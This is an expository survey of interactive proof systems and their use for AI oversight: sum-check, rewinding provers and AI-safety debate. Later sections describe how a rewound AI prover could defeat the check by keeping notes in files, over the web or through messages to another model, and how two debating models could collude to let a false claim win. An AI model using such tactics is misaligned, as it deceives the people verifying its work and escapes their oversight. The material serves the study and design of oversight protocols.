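Khot conjectured in 2002 that it is NP-hard to tell unique games that the provers can almost always win from those they can hardly ever win. OpenAI published a proof of this Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) gives the exact statement. For all constants ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a fixed answer length *s* and a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT formulas to unique games. If the formula is satisfiable, the provers can win with probability at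 least 1 − ε, and otherwise they win with probability at most δ. The verifier only checks that the two *s*-bit answers differ by a prescribed string.

With ε and δ both set to 1%, a verifier can check any claim in NP by asking each of two separated provers one question of O(log *n*) bits. Honest provers fail at most 1% of the time, and dishonest ones succeed at most 1% of the time. The new theorem makes the check much simpler but does not extend the range of claims that a verifier can check. The PCP theorem, combined with Raz's result, already gave one-question games for all of NP, with any constant soundness error and honest provers who never fail. Before the new theorem, the best such result for unique games had honest provers winning only about half the time.

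Unless P = NP, ε cannot be zero. If the provers can win every time, a computer can find their strategy quickly. It guesses the answer to one question, which forces the answers to all connected questions, and tries another guess if it meets a contradiction. With 10-bit answers, this takes at most 1,024 guesses for each connected part of the game. A single faulty constraint can make the forced answers that follow it wrong, so the method fails when even the best strategy sometimes loses.

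The same difficulty affects Max-Cut, the problem of two-colouring a network so that as few borders as possible clash. Goemans and Williamson's algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible number of clash-free borders. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a separate, direct proof that guaranteeing any higher fixed fraction is NP-hard.

OpenAI's proof of the conjecture comes with a 475-file Lean version, which Xie says also proves a PCP theorem in Dinur's style from scratch. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. Xie notes that the number of possible answers in the games grows like a tower of exponentials as one of the proof's error parameters shrinks, so the games are not practical protocols.

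### Interactive oracle proofs

Practical proof systems usually combine long proofs with interaction. In an interactive oracle proof, which Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner introduced in 2016, the prover sends a long string in each round, and the verifier reads only a few places in it and replies with random coins. If the prover sends only one string, the system is a PCP, and if the verifier reads every string in full, it is an ordinary interactive proof. The strings can be shorter because the prover tailors each new one to the verifier's coins and does not have to prepare for every possible challenge.

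A widely used example, called FRI, tests whether a table contains the values of a polynomial *f* of low degree:

1. Split *f* into even and odd powers, so that *f*(X) = *g*(X²) + X*h*(X²).
2. The verifier sends a random number *a*, and the prover sends a table for *g* + *ah*. This polynomial has half the degree, and its table has half as many entries.
3. They repeat this until only a constant remains. The verifier then checks at random places that each table follows from the one before.

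If *f* = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³, then *g* = 1 + 3Y and *h* = 2 + 4Y. For *a* = 5, the next polynomial is 11 + 23Y, which equals 34 at Y = 1. To check this value, the verifier reads *f*(1) = 10 and *f*(−1) = −2. Half their sum is *g*(1) = 4 and half their difference is *h*(1) = 6, so the value should be 4 + 5 × 6 = 34. For a polynomial of degree below 2^20 and a first table of 2^22 entries, one such check through all 20 rounds reads about 40 of some eight million entries in total. The verifier repeats the check at several places to reduce the error.

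Instead of sending these tables, the prover commits to each one with a hash function, which turns any data into a 32-byte value. It hashes the entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains, and it sends that value before it sees the next coins. To reveal an entry of a table with 2^22 entries, it sends the entry along with 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, that link the entry to that value. Changing an entry afterwards would require two different pieces of data with the same hash. Such pairs exist, so a prover with unlimited computing power could cheat, and soundness now holds only against provers who cannot find one.

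Many systems replace the verifier's random coins with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, so that anyone can check the proof later without taking part in the exchange. A cheating prover can then retry in private until the hash gives coins that let a false proof pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2^-80, a prover who makes 2^40 attempts succeeds with probability at most 2^-40, or about one in a trillion.

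## When correctness depends on human judgement

The proof systems described so far check computations that the verifier could write out in full as a list of gates. Many tasks that people give to AI models don't have this form. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of training a language model to write legal contracts. Whether a passage is right depends on human judgement, and it would cost too much to have an expert read every contract the model produces in training. A program can split a contract into passages, put each one to a lawyer and combine the answers, but nobody can write out the lawyer's judgement as a list of gates.

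### The person as an oracle

Theorists model such a program as a circuit with an extra kind of gate, called an oracle gate. Ordinary gates compute AND, OR and NOT. An oracle gate takes a string, such as a passage with a question about it, and outputs the person's answer as a single bit. A program that asks a lawyer about 1,000 passages has 1,000 oracle gates, and its ordinary gates turn the answers into a verdict.

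The prover can query the oracle too. When the oracle represents a person's judgement, this corresponds to an AI model that correctly predicts what the person would say. The verifier can ask the person directly, but each question takes the person's time, so the aim is to ask very few. The oracle is a fixed function, so the same question always gets the same answer, regardless of what was asked before.

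A proof system relativises if its completeness, soundness and efficiency hold for every oracle. Nobody knows which function describes a given person's judgement, so a theorem that holds only for some oracles may not apply to that person.

### Where sum-check breaks down

Suppose a person would judge each of eight summaries fair (1) or unfair (0), and a prover claims that exactly five are fair. If the summaries are numbered 000 to 111, the claim is about a sum over all 0/1 settings of three variables, which sum-check can verify. The verifier picks random numbers along the way, say 10, 50 and 3, and in the last step needs a value at the point (10, 50, 3). No summary has that number, so the verifier can't get the value by asking the person.

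Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable matches the eight answers, but its value at (10, 50, 3) depends on all of them. Changing the verdict on summary 111 from unfair to fair changes that value by 10 × 50 × 3 = 1,500, which is 45 modulo 97, and changing any of the other seven verdicts also changes it. The verifier would have to ask about all eight summaries, and then it would not need a prover. This problem doesn't arise with a logical formula, because the verifier can put any numbers into the formula's polynomial.

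A different protocol with a single prover would not help in general. Consider the claim that a person would object to none of 2^n documents. A computer with polynomial memory can ask about them one by one, so this problem is in PSPACE when every machine can query the person's judgement as an oracle. But the judgements are like the hidden bits in the search for a 1, so the verifier has to ask the person about at least a third of the documents, however long it talks to the prover. Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that the equality of IP and PSPACE fails for almost every random oracle, not only for specially built ones. The equality survives if the verifier may also query the oracle's polynomial at points like (10, 50, 3), but these points don't correspond to documents, so a person can't judge them. Adding a second prover who argues for the opposite answer also recovers all of PSPACE.

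Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute drew from this the rule of thumb, which Chen and colleagues adopt, that a theorem about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety. Irving and Marshall don't define exactly which results count as non-relativising, and they would welcome an application that broke the rule, since techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful. The rule also applies only when the checker is something as messy as a person. If a program can check the answer, as when a model has to sort a list, sum-check and related protocols still work. Relativising is also not enough by itself, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the machine's.

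### When every answer matters

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that efficient checking is impossible for some computations with an oracle. ROM stands for "random oracle model", in which the oracle's answers are random and independent. For every time limit *t*, some problem can be decided in *t* steps with the oracle, but no prover can convince a verifier that makes only o(*t*) queries. A verifier working alone needs at most *t* queries, so a prover can reduce the number of queries by at most a constant factor. The result holds even if the prover and verifier interact over many rounds. It also holds if soundness is only required against polynomial-time provers, so cryptography doesn't help.

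The proof relies on outputs that depend on every answer. Suppose a program shows a person 1,000 passages and outputs whether the person objects to an even number of them. The verifier asks the person *k* questions of its own.

1. Suppose the number is even. By completeness, the honest prover convinces the verifier of this with probability at least 2/3.
2. Pick one of the 1,000 passages at random and reverse the person's answer to it. The number is now odd.
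3. A cheating prover behaves exactly as the honest prover did before the change. It only has to pretend that one answer is different, so this takes no more work than being honest.
4. The verifier notices a difference only if it asks about that passage, which happens with probability at most *k*/1,000. It therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − *k*/1,000.

Soundness requires this probability to be at most 1/3, so the verifier must ask at least 334 questions. An argument system in the random oracle model has to work only for most oracles, so Barbara and colleagues pair oracles that differ in one such answer and apply this reasoning to the pairs.

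They also proved a lower bound on the length of the proof. To prove a claim of the form "there is a string of *t* bits for which the oracle gives *t* favourable answers", the prover must send on the order of *t* bits even if the verifier can make any polynomial number of queries, so it can do little better than send the string itself.

Human judgement is more predictable than a random oracle. In slides on the theorem, Barbara and colleagues arrange oracles on a scale from structured to random. At the structured end, one can learn the oracle and then use an ordinary proof system. For human judgement, that would mean training a model to predict a person's answers and building the model into the circuit. The proof would then be about the model's answers, and a prover could exploit any question on which the model and the person disagree.

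### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

The impossibility theorem does not rule out proofs about less fragile computations. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same no matter which of the oracle's answers are changed, as long as they make up at most a fraction ε of the total. If later questions depend on earlier answers, changing an answer may lead the program to ask different questions from then on. Only the altered answers count towards the fraction, not these knock-on effects.

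Suppose the program outputs whether the person finds more than half of 1,000 passages acceptable, and the person would accept 300. A prover has to lie about at least 201 answers to make the output "yes". If it must write down all 1,000 answers before the verifier picks any, each random check finds a lie with probability at least 20%. The chance that all 50 checks miss is at most 0.8^50, or about one in 70,000. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of false answers, not the number of passages, so 50 would also be enough for a million passages with the same proportions.

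A live prover doesn't have to write anything down first. It could lie only about passages that the verifier leaves alone. Chen and colleagues prevent this with an interactive proof of proximity. In this kind of protocol, the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list, and it rejects with high probability if the list is far from every list that would support the claim. When no question depends on an earlier answer, their protocol has four steps:

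1. The prover runs the whole program and records every question with the person's answer.
2. The two parties run the proof of proximity for the claim that these answers lead to the stated output. At the end, the verifier has a short list of entries that it needs to see.
3. The prover sends those questions and answers. The verifier puts the same questions to the person and compares.
4. With the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, the prover shows that the program really would have asked these questions. Otherwise it could swap a question about a bad passage for one about a harmless passage.

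If the stated output is false, robustness implies that the true list of answers is far from every list that would support that output. The proof of proximity therefore fails unless the prover misreports some entries, and the last two steps detect such misreporting.

Questions that depend on earlier answers make this harder, because the verifier needs those answers to work out what the program should have asked. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. At the start, the prover sends a checksum for each level. Of the lists close to the correct one, only one fits a given checksum, so the prover cannot switch between them later. The parties then run one proof of proximity per level, from the last level back to the first.

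In another version, the prover commits to the whole list with a hash tree, proves that the committed list leads to the output, and opens 2/ε random entries for the verifier to check against the oracle. The verifier does much less work, but the protocol is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time and cannot break the hash function.

Chen and colleagues also treat oracles that are low-degree polynomials, and the computation need not be robust for these. The prover commits to a polynomial *G* that encodes all its questions and a polynomial *F* that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random number *u* and makes one oracle query to check that *F*(*u*) is the oracle's answer to *G*(*u*). If even one recorded answer is false, *F* and the polynomial formed by applying the oracle to *G* are different polynomials of limited degree, so they rarely agree at a random point. A database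 can serve as such an oracle once someone has extended it to a polynomial, but a person can't, because *G*(*u*) is usually not a question in any language. Sum-check has the same obstacle.

### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that an AI model runs on a computer that the verifier may control. The verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask something else, so the model has no memory of the first question when it answers the second.

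On the map of Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, a verifier that can rewind asks for Belgium's colour, restores the prover to its saved state and asks for France's. The answers the prover would give from that state form a fixed colouring, so the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is the same as with a written colouring, and twice as high as with two separated provers. More generally, Guan and colleagues show that a rewindable prover can prove whatever separated provers can, with the same soundness error.

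Rewinding is an old tool in cryptography, but mostly inside soundness proofs, where an imaginary procedure rewinds a cheating prover to extract what it knows. Chen and colleagues use it that way to analyse their hash-tree version. Guan and colleagues give the power to the actual verifier. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the program and records the oracle's answers and the value of every gate. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, in which any two valid encodings differ in many places. It keeps the result instead of sending it.
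2. The parties run an interactive oracle proof that the record is consistent and leads to the stated output. Whenever the verifier wants to read an entry of one of the prover's long strings, it restores the prover to the moment when it fixed that string and asks for the entry.
3. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε oracle gates at random and recovers the recorded question and answer for each, again by rewinding.
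4. It puts these questions to the oracle and accepts only if every answer matches.

For ε = 0.2, the verifier samples nine gates. If the output is false but the record is consistent, more than 20% of the recorded answers are wrong, and the nine samples all miss them with probability at most 1/6. The other parts of the protocol add at most 1/12 each, so the total soundness error is at most 1/3. Repeating the whole protocol 26 times brings the error below 2^-40.

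The theorem covers every oracle and every robust computation whose questions are short compared with the computation as a whole. An honest prover always succeeds, and its running time is proportional to the size of the circuit. The verifier must read the circuit once in advance but can reuse this preparation for any number of inputs. The table compares the resources the verifier needs with those needed in the earlier protocols, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors, the length of the questions and the overhead of repetition. Here ℓ is the number of oracle gates, *d* the number of levels, *D* the depth of the circuit, and *n* and *m* the lengths of the input and output.

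| Protocol | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, proofs of proximity | *d*/ε | *d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | Every prover |
| Chen and colleagues, hash tree | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | Polynomial-time provers |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | 1 | *n* | Polynomial-time provers |
| Guan and colleagues, rewinding | 1/ε | *n* + *m* + 1/ε | Every prover that the verifier can rewind |

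Proofs of proximity save the person's time but not necessarily the verifier's. For a million questions and ε = 0.2, the term εℓ*D* is 200,000 times the depth. A computation that tolerates 20% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier can run the protocol with ε = 0.001 instead. The term then falls to 1,000 times the depth, but the person must answer about 1,000 questions per level instead of about 5. Rewinding avoids this trade-off.

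Soundness fails if the prover can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. With access to a file, the prover could note that it had called Belgium red, read the note after the restore and call France blue. It would then pass every time. A model with web access, or one that can send messages to another running model, could do the same. The saved state must also include the source of the prover's random choices. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, another paper from October 2026, includes this requirement in its definition by having the rewound party continue with the same random bits.

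Rewinding doesn't get around the impossibility theorem either. In the example with an even number of objections, the cheating prover answers from every saved state just as an honest one would, so restoring a state reveals nothing.

### Testing the protocol on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tried their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In place of the human judge, they used a small classifier trained to guess the digit from only six nonzero pixels, and it was right for 59.4% of random selections. Given six pixels and a candidate digit, the oracle answered yes if the classifier guessed that digit. The circuit queried the oracle about many random selections from one image and output yes if more than half of the answers were yes.

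The researchers used 50 images and increased the number of oracle gates from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million). The median ε stayed close to 0.31, and the soundness error was at most 2^-40. The verifier needed about 76 oracle queries at every size, with medians between 74 and 80. This agrees with the theory, since 0.69^77 is just below 2^-41. If a person took ten seconds over each answer, 80 answers would take 13 minutes and 2^26 answers would take about 21 years.

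The savings in computing time were smaller, because the classifier's answers were stored in a table and took almost no time to look up. The verifier was faster than evaluating the circuit directly only when the circuit had more than about seven million gates. At the largest size, the verifier took 12% as long as direct evaluation, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

Guan and colleagues point out that this experiment did not need the prover. A verifier can estimate a majority by sampling about as many answers itself. A prover is useful when the program processes the answers further or when later questions depend on earlier answers, but the experiment included neither case. The researchers also chose images for which the smallest circuit had an ε of at least 1/8, so the results don't show how common robustness is.

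A second experiment compared the speed of a prover using rewinding with that of one using cryptography. Flock is a fast proof system for checking large batches of BLAKE3 hash computations, which involve no oracle. Guan and colleagues kept Flock's underlying interactive oracle proof but replaced its hash commitments with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. On the largest batch, its time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. Part of the gain comes from lowering the security level from Flock's target of 128 bits to 40, which is enough because a rewound prover gets only one attempt, observed by the verifier, whereas Flock's prover can retry in private. However, the rewinding proof convinces only a verifier that controls the prover's machine.

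Another reason to avoid cryptography, according to Guan and colleagues, is that AI systems may break it. They cite a 28 October paper that uses the new 3-SAT algorithms to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in subexponential time. Many digital signatures depend on that problem being hard.

These timings assume that saving and restoring the prover takes no time. Copying a large model's state takes time and memory, and the protocol restores that state before every query to a proof string.

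Unlike the classifier, a person may also answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose a lawyer does this for 5% of questions. An honest prover whose record contains the lawyer's first answers would then pass all 80 checks less than 2% of the time. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, as Arthur did in the taste test, but it would need more checks to keep the same soundness.

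### Which tasks are robust?

Suppose a company wants to know whether most of the million replies its chatbot sent last month were polite, and a human judge would call 80% of them polite. The overall result changes only if at least 300,000 of the judge's answers change, so this computation is robust with ε just under 0.3.

It is not robust for every month. If the judge would call exactly 500,000 replies polite, the right output is "no", but a prover can change it to "yes" by lying about one reply, and 50 random checks would almost certainly miss the lie. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input, which rules out a plain majority vote. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input at hand, but the verifier may not know whether that input is close to the threshold. To be safe, it can demand proof that at least 600,000 replies were polite. A prover would then have to lie about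 at least 100,000 replies to get a false majority accepted. However, the verifier could no longer confirm true majorities between 500,001 and 599,999.

The legal contract example is not robust if every passage has to be right. When exactly one of 1,000 passages is bad, the correct verdict is "no", and a single false answer can change it to "yes". As with the hidden bits, no prover can help the verifier confirm that nothing is wrong. Looking for one backdoor in a large program is fragile in the same way. Guan and colleagues give an example in which a model reads hundreds of pages of company records to determine which laws the company broke. That task is also fragile if a single page can settle the matter.

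Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a person's occasional slips, but it doesn't make the contract robust in their sense. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 1,000 passages. To hide the one bad passage, a prover has to change three of 5,000 answers, or 0.06%, which is a smaller fraction than the one in 1,000, or 0.1%, needed with a single lawyer. Accepting contracts in which at least 99% of passages are right would make the task robust whenever the true share is well away from 99%, but an accepted contract could still contain a clause that ruins the client.

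A prover would be most useful for a robust task that a verifier cannot settle by sampling. One candidate is a program that trains a classifier on a million human judgements and then applies it to a new case. Without a prover, the verifier would have to collect all the judgements and train the classifier itself. The protocols would apply if changing any 1% of the judgements, even 1% chosen by an adversary, left the classifier's verdict the same. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust in this way.

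Chen and colleagues also point out that the verifier must have the program, even if it cannot run it. The verifier has to know which questions the program would ask and how it would combine the answers. If people don't know how to break a task down into such questions, there is no circuit to check, and the paper lists this case as an open problem.

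## Two provers arguing against each other

When a program consults a person, a verifier with one prover can check the program efficiently only if its output would stay the same despite some wrong answers from the person. Adding a second prover who argues for the opposite verdict removes this restriction. For example, if the person would object to just one of 2^60 documents, the second prover can name that document, and the verifier asks the person a single question.

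In a debate, Alice argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. Both see the input and each other's messages, whereas the rival provers of O₂P know only the input's length. The debaters take turns writing polynomially many messages of polynomial length. A polynomial-time verifier then reads the exchange and names one winner, so the game is zero-sum. A debate decides a problem if Alice can force a win on every yes-input and Bob can force a win on every no-input.

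### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

We can write any debate, like the map-colouring game, as a formula that alternates "there is" and "for all". Alice chooses at each "there is", Bob chooses at each "for all", and Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true. The debaters can settle who wins the colouring game by playing it. The verifier only has to check that each move was legal and see who ran out of legal moves.

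Every problem in PSPACE can be decided by a debate between two provers. A computer with *s* bits of memory has at most 2^s possible states, so if it ever accepts, it does so within 2^s steps. Once it accepts, we can let it stay in its accepting state.

1. Alice claims that the computer gets from its starting state to the accepting state in 2^s steps, and she writes down the state halfway.
2. Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice must now defend a claim about 2^(s−1) steps, so she writes down the state halfway through those.
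3. After *s* rounds, the claim is about a single step, which the verifier checks.

If Alice's original claim is true, she gives the true midpoints, and Bob can only pick true claims. If it is false, at least one of the two halves is false whatever midpoint she gives, and Bob picks a false half every time. A computation with 100 bits of memory may last 10^30 steps, but the debate takes 100 rounds.

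Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any debate by searching all possible exchanges, as it can for an interactive proof.

Both directions hold with any oracle. If the disputed step is an oracle query, the verifier makes that query itself, and the searching computer can query the oracle whenever the verifier would. Neither direction requires evaluating a polynomial at points where the oracle is undefined, which is the step where sum-check fails.

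In the earlier example of eight summaries, suppose a person would call three of the first four fair and two of the last four, but Alice claims that six are fair in total. She has to split her six between the two halves, and says three and three. Bob disputes the second half. Alice splits its three into one for the first pair and two for the second. The person would call only one summary in the second pair fair, so Bob disputes that pair and then the unfair summary in it. The verifier asks the person about this one summary, and Alice loses. With a million summaries, the debate would take 20 rounds, and the verifier would still ask the person only one question.

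The same halving settles whether a person objects to an even number of 1,000 passages. The verifier needs to ask at least 334 questions with a single prover but only one with two rival provers, provided that Bob exposes a false claim.

### From alternating machines to AI safety

*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) credits Chandra and Stockmeyer with showing that games of perfect information can decide every problem in PSPACE. Their work in the 1970s introduced alternating machines, which make two kinds of choices. The machine accepts at the first kind if at least one option leads to acceptance, and at the second only if every option does.

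In a refereed game, the verifier may also toss coins and keep its messages to one prover hidden from the other. Feige and Kilian proved that two competing provers can convince such a verifier of the right answer to any problem in EXP, the problems decidable in exponential time. Koller and Megiddo had already shown that these games cannot decide any problem outside EXP. Hidden information makes the games harder to solve because the best strategy may be random, as in rock-paper-scissors. The known method for finding it uses the whole game tree, which is exponentially large.

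P is provably smaller than EXP, so a verifier in a refereed game is provably more powerful than a polynomial-time computer without coins. For debates with only public messages, the same conclusion would require a proof that P ≠ PSPACE. Feige and Kilian's proof uses the polynomial encoding behind sum-check. According to the entry *RG* in a catalogue of complexity classes, only the upper bound, that refereed games decide nothing outside EXP, holds with every oracle. With two turns the games decide exactly PSPACE, and *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) listed the power of games with a constant number of turns greater than two as an open question.

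Canetti, Riva and Rothblum applied the idea to cloud computing in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client gives the same computation to several servers and gets the right answer as long as one of them is honest, even if all the others return the same wrong answer. When two servers disagree, the client searches for a step where their computations diverge. The servers send hashes of their memory at intermediate steps, and the client repeatedly halves the search range, keeping a half that starts with matching hashes and ends with different ones. When one step is left, the client checks it itself. A computation of 2^30 steps takes 30 rounds of halving.

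An honest server only has to run the computation and answer questions about it, so it does not need unlimited computing power. The protocol assumes that no server can find two pieces of data with the same hash. The researchers' prototype, Quin, works with ordinary Windows programs.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models to debate in front of a human judge. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument instead of comparing all the arguments for and against each place. The verifier in the PSPACE theorem also sees only one path through an exponentially large tree of possible debates.

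The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the formal game, this follows from the rules because the debater on the true side always has a winning strategy. Irving and colleagues treat whether it holds with human judges as an empirical question, and they describe the theorem as an analogy.

### How little of a debate the verifier has to read

A polynomial-time verifier may still have to read a long transcript, and people have limited time to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the input and the transcript combined, to name the right winner. The debaters see the whole input, have unlimited computing power, and may write as much as they like.

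The main technique is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a computation and the other points to one wrong step. Suppose everyone knows a circuit of two-input gates that computes the answer.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, ending with a 1 for the output.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The verifier reads the gate's number, Alice's value for it, and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if her value does not follow from the inputs, or if he has named the output gate and its value is 0.

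If the answer is yes, Alice writes the true values and Bob has no error to point to. If the answer is no, she must either write 0 for the output or write a wrong value for some gate. The verifier reads log₂(size) bits for the gate's number and three more for the values. For a circuit with 2^30 gates, the verifier reads 33 bits, while Alice writes about a billion.

For example, a circuit with 999,999 gates can compute whether a million bits contain an even number of 1s, so the verifier needs to read only 23 bits. Without the provers, it would have to read all million. Twenty-three is close to the minimum. A verifier that reads *k* bits, choosing each position after seeing the previous bits, can reach fewer than 2^k different positions over all possible runs. If the answer can depend on any of the *n* input bits, the verifier must be able to reach all of them, so *k* must be at least log₂ *n*,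 or 20 for a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a verifier that flips coins and errs with probability at most 1/3 still has to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

Their main theorem is that debates with a verifier that reads O(log *n*) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, the class of problems that a computer can decide with polynomial memory and a trusted advice string for each input length.

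Extending an ordinary debate for the problem shows that O(log *n*) bits are enough. A circuit with polynomially many gates can compute the original verifier's decision. After the debate, Alice writes out the values of all gates in this circuit, and Bob points to one. If the circuit has *m* gates, the new verifier reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits, which is O(log *n*).

For the converse, suppose the verifier reads at most *a* log₂ *n* bits. Across all possible answers, it can read fewer than *n*^a different positions. The debaters can skip every round that it never reads, because an honest debater can imagine any reply to the skipped message and continue from there. This leaves a debate of polynomial length. The advice string lists which position the verifier reads next after each sequence of answers and which verdict it gives. With this advice, a computer with polynomial memory can search through all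 possible exchanges.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. The theorem does not guarantee so few in general, because O(log *n*) hides a constant factor. If the verifier's circuit has *n*³ gates, the bound for the same input is 63 bits.

In an older theorem, the verifier reads even fewer bits of the debate. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that a verifier that tosses O(log *n*) coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The debaters encode their messages so that small differences become large ones, and the debater arguing for yes finally adds a probabilistically checkable proof that the original verifier would have accepted. The 2026 theorem counts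 the input bits the verifier reads and allows no error, whereas the 1995 theorem counts only bits of the debate and lets the verifier wrongly accept a no-input with a fixed probability.

Proving that a specific problem needs many more than log₂ *n* bits would be hard. If a problem in NP needed log₂ *n* + 6 bits, every circuit for it would have at least 8*n* gates. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported that the highest lower bound proven for an explicit problem was about 5*n* gates, so proving even the log₂ *n* + 6 bound would have been a breakthrough.

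### Questioning copies of the opponent

Some claims are about objects too long to write out. Suppose Alice claims that a map with 2^60 regions, described by a short program, has a three-colouring. If Bob asks her for the colours of two neighbouring regions, she can make up two different colours on the spot.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, encountered a similar problem in debates between people about physics. In an argument about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice with the air, depending on which part of the argument was under attack. Their remedy was to let a debater question several copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with each other. They called this cross-examination too, although it gives the debaters more power than pointing to an error in a written computation does.

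Copies of Alice make the map colouring easy to check. Bob names a border and asks one copy about the region on one side and another copy about the region on the other. The verifier runs the program to confirm that the regions touch and compares the two colours. As with a rewound prover, copies that start from the same saved state with the same random choices all answer from one fixed colouring. If no valid colouring exists, some pair of touching regions must share a colour, and Bob can find that pair because his computing power is unlimited. If a valid colouring exists, an honest Alice's copies all answer from it, so the two colours always differ.

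Bob can also catch a dishonest Alice whose copies answer at random. Each region has a colour that her copies choose with probability at least 1/3. Some two neighbouring regions must have the same most likely colour, so two independent copies, each asked about one of these regions, both give that colour with probability at least 1/9. If Bob asks 40 fresh pairs of copies about these two regions, he sees a clash more than 99% of the time.

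Colouring such maps is among the hardest problems in NEXP, so debate with copies can decide every problem in that class. The argument also works with an oracle, as long as each oracle question is short enough for the verifier to ask. In that case, Alice's copies answer questions about a record of an exponentially long computation, and Bob points to a step that does not follow. Because Bob finds any inconsistency in the copies' answers, the verifier does not need the polynomial tests used in the proof for two cooperating provers.

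| Provers | Problems the verifier can decide | Does the proof hold with any oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| One | PSPACE | No |
| Two rivals, public messages | PSPACE | Yes |
| Two rivals, private messages | EXP | Only the upper bound |
| Two partners who cannot communicate | NEXP | No |
| Two rivals who can question copies | At least NEXP | Yes, for short oracle questions |

Barnes and colleagues think that the general game with copies has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two debaters use, at least one could do better by switching. A debater's copies need to agree with one another while remaining unpredictable to an opponent who is also a copy. If there is no equilibrium, training might never settle on the honest play that the theorem describes.

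### When both debaters want the same wrong verdict

All these theorems assume that the debater on the true side can win and tries to. If Alice's claim is true and she plays well, she wins against any Bob. If it is false, she loses only if Bob can find the flaw and wants to expose it. A Bob with limited computing power may be unable to find the flaw, and even one with unlimited computing power may prefer not to expose it.

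Suppose Alice gets one of 2^30 gates wrong, and both debaters gain if the verifier accepts her false claim. Bob can help her by naming a different gate. The verifier then reads 33 bits, finds no error and accepts. If it also checked one gate at random, it would catch the lie about once in a billion debates. Sum-check and probabilistically checkable proofs don't have this weakness, because their soundness doesn't depend on anyone wanting to expose a lie.

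Suppose the winner of each debate gets 1 point and the loser gets 0, but both also get *b* points whenever the verifier accepts a false claim. If Alice lies, Bob gets 1 point for exposing her and *b* for letting her win. In a single debate, Bob therefore does better by staying silent only if the shared gain *b* is greater than 1.

Over many debates, a much smaller shared gain can be enough. Suppose a coin toss decides who argues for the false side in each debate, and accepting the false side's case always brings the shared gain *b*. If both debaters always expose lies, each wins half the time and averages 1/2 point. If they agree to let the liar win, each averages 1/2 + *b*. Any positive *b* makes this deal worthwhile, as long as each debater can rely on the other to keep it. Irving and colleagues point out that remembering past debates does not change optimal play in a zero-sum game, but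 this no longer holds once there is a shared gain. However, training that rewards a debater only for winning the current debate gives it a reason to break the deal.

Designers can also create a shared gain by accident. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, and warned that the two could then collude on lies that sound consistent. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020) argues that other changes that look helpful might break debate in the same way. For instance, if both debaters are penalized when a debate ends without a clear result, Bob may not point out a flaw because explaining it might only confuse the judge.

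Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that one debater was completely honest. They reasoned that this assumption need not hold in every debate, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, it is the best strategy however the judge rules when both debaters lie. This argument concerns optimal play in a zero-sum game, so it does not cover debaters who can both gain from the same outcome. Barnes and colleagues also warned that a judge who rewards only complete honesty may give a model in training no reason to become slightly less dishonest.

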